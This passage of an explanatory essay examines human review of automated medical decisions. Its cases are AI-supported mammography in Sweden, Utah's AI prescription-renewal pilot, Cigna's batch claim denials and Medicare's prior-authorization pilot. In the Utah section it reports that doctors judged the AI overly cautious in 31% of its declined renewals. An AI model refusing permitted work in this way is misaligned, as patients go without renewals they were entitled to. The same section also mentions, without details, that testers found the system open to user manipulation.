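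Radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group without AI, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Gommers argued that the results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workloads, which would free them for other clinical work and might shorten waiting times (AJMC's *Change is Coming*).

### Why the result is non-inferiority

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, whereas most trials test whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as needing fewer radiologists. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20%, so they would accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a larger increase in the interval cancer rate compared with double reading. Double reading had a rate of 1.76 per 1,000, so a 20%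 increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

The test uses the ratio of the two rates and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well:

1.55 / 1.76 ≈ 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18

The upper end, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the AI procedure passed. Showing that it was superior would have required an upper end below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

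The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. The standard deviation of that difference from chance alone is roughly √(82 + 93), or 13. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least 11 would appear in about 41% of such trials.

Some commentators nevertheless treated the 12% difference as an established benefit. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called it a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that favors AI-supported reading, more accurately describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

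The margin is a judgment about how many additional missed cancers would be acceptable in return for the savings. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed the test. A smaller margin would also have required a larger trial, and this trial already needed 100,000 women.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The improvement is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If all of those would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Many of the 76 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have caught, or that would never have harmed the woman. Earlier detection may help her if the cancer is of the first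 kind, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer is harmless.

Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the additional cancers mattered. Most were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening round would help show whether the additional detections mattered, because earlier detection should leave fewer advanced cancers to find. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

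### What the trial leaves open

All the women lived in one part of Sweden, and the sites used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. A program that buys a different product, or a later version of the same one, would have to assume that the trial's results still apply. Swedish radiologists also recall few women, about 2% in this trial, so the effect on false alarms could differ elsewhere.

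Eleven of the sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' screening experience. A newer radiologist might depend more on the second reader or gain more from the AI.

Two other prospective studies also support using AI, but they tested different changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which met the study's own test of non-inferiority. In a Korean program with one reader per mammogram, adding AI raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across these studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

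It's also unclear how reading fewer mammograms affects radiologists. If a program cuts readings by 44% and keeps all its staff, someone who used to read 5,000 a year will read about 2,800. The trial could not show the long-term effect, partly because its radiologists kept practicing without AI in about half their sessions. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. A program that adopts AI for everyone would have no sessions without it.

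### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias could weaken the one human reading that most women still get. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

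| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may reflect how much the right ones helped. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Still, the drop was large at every level of experience, which makes it hard to dismiss.

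The more worrying error in the Swedish procedure is a cancer that the software fails to flag. If the software gives a mammogram with a small tumor a score of 4, a single radiologist will read it, knowing that the software rates it low-risk, and no mark will point to the tumor. The researchers intended the scores to influence radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

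AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of such misses led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed they also looked slightly less closely at those images. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

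MASAI is the best evidence against the concern these experiments raise, because its radiologists worked with a real system that made mistakes and still found more cancers overall. The benefits outweighed any automation bias. But the balance could change with a weaker product, or as radiologists come to trust the software more. Detection increased by about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust may be one reason for the larger increase, but the same trust does harm when the AI is wrong.

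Hiding the marks until the end of the reading is a sensible safeguard, much like asking auditors to form their own view before they see the machine's. It is only partial because the risk score is visible throughout. Dratsch has suggested showing readers how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)). Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model made 44 physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of AI training.

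In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. The old screening procedure may have had a similar bias when the second radiologist could see the first one's decision.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Reviewing gives doctors practice as well as catching errors, so automating it can also affect how well they work without the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unassisted colonoscopies studied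 from the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking or make clear how patients ended up in the unassisted group after AI arrived. One known difference between the patients should have raised the rate rather than lowered it, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per procedure hardly changed.

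A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% afterwards, which was no real change from the start after adjusting for differences between patients.

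Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other patients during the same months, while the Norwegian team measured skill after taking the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a modest loss, since it had few doctors and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

Neither study involved mammograms, but a screening program that uses AI every day would resemble the Polish centers more than the Norwegian ones. In such a program, a loss of unassisted skill would matter mainly when the software fails and radiologists have to read without it. Programs could check for skill loss by having radiologists read a small random share of mammograms without AI.

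### What screening programs have done

Some Swedish regions were already planning to introduce AI-supported mammography when the trial's main result, on interval cancers, was still eight months away. A presentation in May 2025 (Sjödin, 2025) listed Skåne, Värmland, Halland and Jämtland among them. By then the researchers had published only the figures on detection and workload. Skåne had also commissioned its own assessment, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), whose expert group included Lång. Few people know the subject better than Lång, but experts with no part in the trial would have provided a more independent check.

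In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services could consider adopting the procedure. Norway and England have chosen to run their own trials. By December 2025, Norway had recruited about 57,000 of a planned 140,000 women and hoped to reach the full number during 2026, according to slides from its public health institute, FHI (2025). Norway's Cancer Registry is responsible for introducing AI in a controlled way, and officials were still discussing how quickly to introduce it and what monitoring it would need.

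England launched a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It tests whether software can replace the human second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The National Health Service had begun recruiting by early December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

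## Prescription renewals in Utah: a dispute over what is routine

Radiologists and health officials agree that reading a mammogram takes judgment, even when software does part of the work, but doctors and state officials in Utah disagree about whether renewing a prescription takes judgment too. The state has allowed Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health service, to renew patients' prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at first with a doctor checking each renewal and eventually without that check.

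### What a doctor decides

A refill is different from a renewal, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A pharmacist dispenses a refill under an authorization that is still valid. Once the authorized refills run out, the patient needs a renewal, which generally only a licensed prescriber can give, as Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

Suppose a patient who has taken metformin for diabetes for five years asks for another 90-day supply. The doctor checks that the drug and dose match the record and considers whether anything has changed. A kidney test might show that the dose is no longer safe, a specialist might have added a drug that interacts with metformin, or the patient's blood sugar might have risen despite the treatment. The doctor can renew the prescription, change it, order a test or ask the patient to come in.

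Many doctors probably do less than this. Mello points out that renewal requests by email are unpaid work on top of a heavy administrative load, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that in some clinics a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with only a brief look at recent tests, though it concedes that there is little national data on how closely clinicians look. A renewal that calls for judgment in principle may therefore get only a nominal review. Doctronic's supporters tend to describe how clinicians actually handle renewals, while its critics tend to describe the judgment that renewals call for.

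### How renewals became administrative work

The description of renewals as routine came from Doctronic, the company that proposed automating them. In its proposal to the state, it offered to automate "routine, guideline-based prescription refill workflows" and to take over "repetitive administrative tasks". It argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. All but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who run out of medicine can end up in the hospital. Doctronic concluded that a routine refill was a lower-risk encounter and could receive less regulatory scrutiny.

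The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. The office accepted the proposal and adopted much of its wording. Its public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics".

State officials called renewals administrative when explaining why a machine could do them, but they have also described the same step as clinical. The Utah Department of Commerce's January announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the pilot the first state program to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making". While arguing in its May memorandum that the company should not disclaim liability, the Office wrote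 that Doctronic was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

### What the agreement allows

The state and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The signed text, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, includes the company's proposal as a binding schedule.

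Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize a renewal. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the AI only renews prescriptions and the company follows its safety plan. It also will not discipline clinicians who only serve as the named prescriber for the AI's renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic does not have to keep and supply the medical record that Utah requires of other telehealth providers. Patients can still sue, and either the Office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time.

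The drug list covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, which include most addictive drugs, and injectables. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, for a fee of $4, in these steps:

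1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity, and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with Surescripts, a database of prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and about any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
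4. If the AI judges the renewal "clinically appropriate" under medical guidelines, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, subject to whatever review the pilot requires at that stage.

The AI must also pass to a doctor any case that falls outside the guidelines, looks medically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

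These rules are less mechanical than the term "guideline-based" suggests. "Clinically appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the "adequate" distance in Stanislaus County's standard for wells. Deciding that a case is too complex for the AI also takes judgment, and the AI makes that decision itself unless a patient or pharmacist intervenes.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

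| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Sources disagree about whether the 250 reviews before sending are a total or a count for each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes 250 renewals in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. But the agreement refers to the "first 250 patients processed through the system" and does not mention classes, so the number is a total. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the per-class figure. The list has at least nine classes, so 250 for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before sending.

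By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a dangerous renewal would still be compatible with a true rate of 1.2%. The bound for any one class of drug is much weaker. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 reviews without a dangerous renewal could not rule out a rate of about 10%. Many of the 190 drugs would have one patient or none. If phase two also found no dangerous renewals, the combined 1,250 reviews would lower the overall bound to 0.24%.

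The safety plan lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach. State officials later said the company would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one.

Sampling in phase three could reveal a general decline in quality but would miss most rare errors. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 were dangerous, a random 5% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Even if the sample included a dangerous renewal, the doctor would see it after the prescription had gone out.

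### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", so that the prescriber can adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

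In the Board's view, the need for a new authorization gives someone a reason to ask whether the patient should still be taking the drug. A system could copy the old prescription accurately without checking this. Nonalgorithmic reports that Alan Smith, the Board's chair, told the Associated Press that patients' history or situation has often changed when they return after six months.

Other medical and consumer groups made similar arguments. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote that renewal "is not an administrative exercise". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards. John Whyte of the American Medical Association welcomed AI for administrative tasks and decision support but said that physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions (Fortune, 2026). Doctronic also says it wants to automate administrative tasks, so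 the two sides disagree mainly about whether renewals are administrative.

The Board's description of a renewal is medically sound, but its letter does not show how often doctors work that way. It does not give the number of requests that doctors refuse or change, or the information that leads them to do so. A clinic could learn both from a few thousand past requests. The Board's case would be strong if doctors changed one request in ten after looking at test results, while a rate of one in a thousand would give Doctronic a better argument that the review is nominal, although the doctors might also be missing problems.

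The Board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members thought people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal in advance, and they accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

### The state's reply

The next day, the directors of the Office and the licensing division refused the suspension in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. They denied any financial interest, described the Board as advisory, and suggested that its members had avoided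 the open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

This was a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger. But it relied on the doctor's review that the pilot is meant to remove, so it left the Board's argument about authorization largely unanswered.

On consultation, the state has given some ground. It invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, later set up a joint working group with the Board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Office now lists members of relevant boards among the outside reviewers of new proposals in its *Regulatory Relief Process*. In July, however, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over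 your prescriptions?*

### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a prescription in March, but a full health record might also show that a kidney test in April came back abnormal. To address this gap, the Office considered in its May 6 memorandum whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or offer a free video visit before any renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic would only have to recommend one or the other by the patient's second use of the service, and record the reason if the patient declined.

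The Office argued that a strict rule would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A strict rule might also exclude people who most need the service. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office cited research linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year, though it did not estimate how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

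It is reasonable to compare the AI with ordinary care rather than ideal care, but the Office itself identified weaknesses in the comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's service also mainly covers long-term illness, where test results and other changes over time matter most.

The Office also reasoned that records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic notes, and metformin, for which the memorandum itself describes a kidney test as relevant. The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but a patient may not know the result or what it means. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that "rules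 cannot escalate on data the system does not see," a line Nonalgorithmic quotes, and that public materials do not show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes.

In the same memorandum, the Office proposed stricter treatment for several drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding, have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days. The AI would no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself. These changes would move some renewals back to doctors, drug by drug, which is probably better than deciding whether renewals in general are routine. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, later listed the removal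 of one drug and clearer procedures for others among the pilot's improvements.

### What 99% agreement means

When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which two of Doctronic's founders helped write. The study compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of board-certified clinicians, but did not test prescription renewals.

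The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of the visits, and their treatment plans were aligned in 99.2%. The diagnoses differed in 95 visits and the plans in only 4, so in at least 91 visits the plans were aligned despite different diagnoses. That can be legitimate, since many minor infections call for rest and fluids whatever their exact cause, but the researchers may also have used a loose definition of "aligned". Either way, the test has little bearing on whether the AI would notice the one patient in a hundred whose heart medicine has become unsafe.

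In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of actual cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results (TechTarget). A second doctor who reviewed these cases often thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

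This method can only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some that the first had approved. If a renewal had to satisfy both doctors, the rate could not exceed 91%. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If that information left out an abnormal blood test, they could have agreed with the AI because neither had seen it.

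According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, and it is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, which no reviewer could expect on borderline cases. But it does not establish that patients fare as well, since two doctors with the same incomplete information can make the same mistake. Agreement can also be high because most requests are harmless, just as reviewers of expense claims can agree often when few claims are improper.

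The MASAI trial provided stronger evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups and counted the cancers each method missed. Utah could run a similar trial by randomly assigning willing patients to AI or ordinary renewals, then comparing missed doses, hospital visits and abnormal test results over the next year. But until the AI works without a doctor's prior approval, such a trial would measure the AI and the doctor together.

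### Results so far

During the first five months, the AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with it in 69% of those cases and thought it overly cautious in 31%. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases in which doctors thought it too cautious, the share of renewals would rise from 72% to about 81%. Patients would get faster service, but the AI might also start to approve cases that doctors would have refused. To detect this, the company would need to track a measure such as the share of approvals that doctors consider unsafe, and review enough cases to notice a change.

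After about three months, the Office reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Using analyses that Doctronic supplied, it rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to users who tried to manipulate it. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

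The latest figures, from Doctronic's reports to the state, cover 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data and the radio station KUER published them in October. The low completion rate does not necessarily contradict the earlier 72%, because many patients may have given up or requested an unlisted drug before the AI could make a recommendation.

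If all 13 flagged cases were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, they would make up more than 2%. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and a safety concern is not the same as an injury. But the rule of three applies only when no problems have been found, so it no longer supports even the 1.2% bound from the pilot's first 250 patients unless all the flagged cases came later. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

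In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its announcement. Given the number of requests, the pilot had probably passed 250 patients by September, which suggests that the state was not treating that total as an automatic trigger. In October, Utah went beyond renewals and authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). The Office has also asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 other proposals.

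On November 24 the Office published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" of medical AI. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the output took effect, and have the authority to change or reject it. Reviewing only a sample, reviewing afterwards, or reviewing without enough time or information to judge the case would not count, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would therefore not qualify, and phase one might not qualify when the doctor lacked a necessary blood test. The draft would permit systems without meaningful review only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's, and those agreements could not waive malpractice liability.

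## Insurance denials and the law on human decisions

Utah's draft law would define what a clinician must do for a review to count as meaningful. Many US states have long had a vaguer rule that a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed an average of 50 rejections a minute that software had selected.

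### How Cigna denied claims in batches

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system in 2023. Cigna called it PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company kept a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would pay for each one. Software compared claims with the list and sent any claim whose diagnosis didn't match to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director signed the denial along with dozens of others, without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

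According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. Each month the company gave its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed this, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

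PxDx mostly replaced automatic payments rather than careful reviews. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team designed it, explained that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Individual reviews would probably have cost more than that. The step was therefore already mechanical, but claims were paid automatically until PxDx made them cheap to deny. Muney believed the approach had saved billions of dollars in all, but this is his own unaudited estimate.

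Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said patients have already had the test by the time of the review, so a denial affects who pays and not whether they get care. Muney argued that manual reviews would add administrative costs, that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for useless or harmful care, and that patients can appeal.

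Automatic approval is easy to justify, because if the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna has already decided to pay and a doctor has little to add. Automatic denial is harder to justify, because no list can include every sound reason for a test, and the reason may be in the file that nobody opened. Appeals are also a weak safeguard. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said many would rather pay a few hundred dollars than fight. A small number of successful appeals would therefore reveal little about how many denials were wrong.

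Regulators expect medical directors to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise. On paper, a PxDx denial was therefore a judgment step, and each letter carried a doctor's name. If the former employees are right, it was in practice a mechanical step followed by a nominal review. Auditors have learned that a signature is weak evidence of a review, and the same doubt arises when a company automates privacy reviews required by a regulator's order, as Meta has. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx thought it might be in a "legal gray zone" but said the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said medical directors who only rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

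In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*). He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek permission to represent other patients. The trial is set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

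### What state laws require of the doctor

California already allowed only a doctor or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) added that software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. It also requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in these reviews, but it must take account of the patient's own records, and regulators can inspect it. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it would apply to a simple matching list as well as to AI.

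A doctor who denied claims on medical grounds without opening the files would plainly break this rule. A violation would be harder to prove if the doctor opened each file for ten seconds, because the law sets no minimum review time and no standard for showing that the doctor considered the contents. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) tells insurers to check their tools' performance periodically but includes no test for whether a doctor actually considered the file.

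Other states worded their 2025 laws differently. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer could argue that a quick human signature is enough. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording best addresses what went wrong at Cigna, although outsiders would find it hard to verify that a judgment was independent. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

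### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, has seldom required prior authorization (approval before treatment). Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to request it for certain services or face a review before Medicare pays. Officials chose the services, which include skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations, because of concerns about waste, fraud and harm to patients. Private technology companies review the requests under a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

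The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal in its WISeR pilot. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Like California, CMS lets a machine approve a request but allows only a person to refuse one. This rule helps protect patients from the harm of a wrongful refusal. CMS also defends the pilot on the ground that unnecessary procedures can injure patients, so a wrongful approval may do more than waste money. Yet nobody has to check for that danger when the software approves a request.

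The companies earn a share of the savings from their reviews, so they have a reason to refuse requests. To counter this, CMS audits their decisions, cuts their pay for inaccurate ones, and pays nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies (Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*).

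The pilot started badly. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. In March it questioned the Washington State contractor's pattern of denials. Sixteen hospitals there reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The contractors that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and one said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the agency's letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued for the records, interprets them more harshly. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Requiring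 a person to make each refusal does not help patients whose requests are waiting, and it may lengthen the wait if the contractor has too few clinicians.

Researchers have found that the pilot reduces treatment, but they have not established whether it reduces the treatments that should be reduced. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes Neprash and Barnett's study of the pilot's first six months.

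| Services | Change in the six pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

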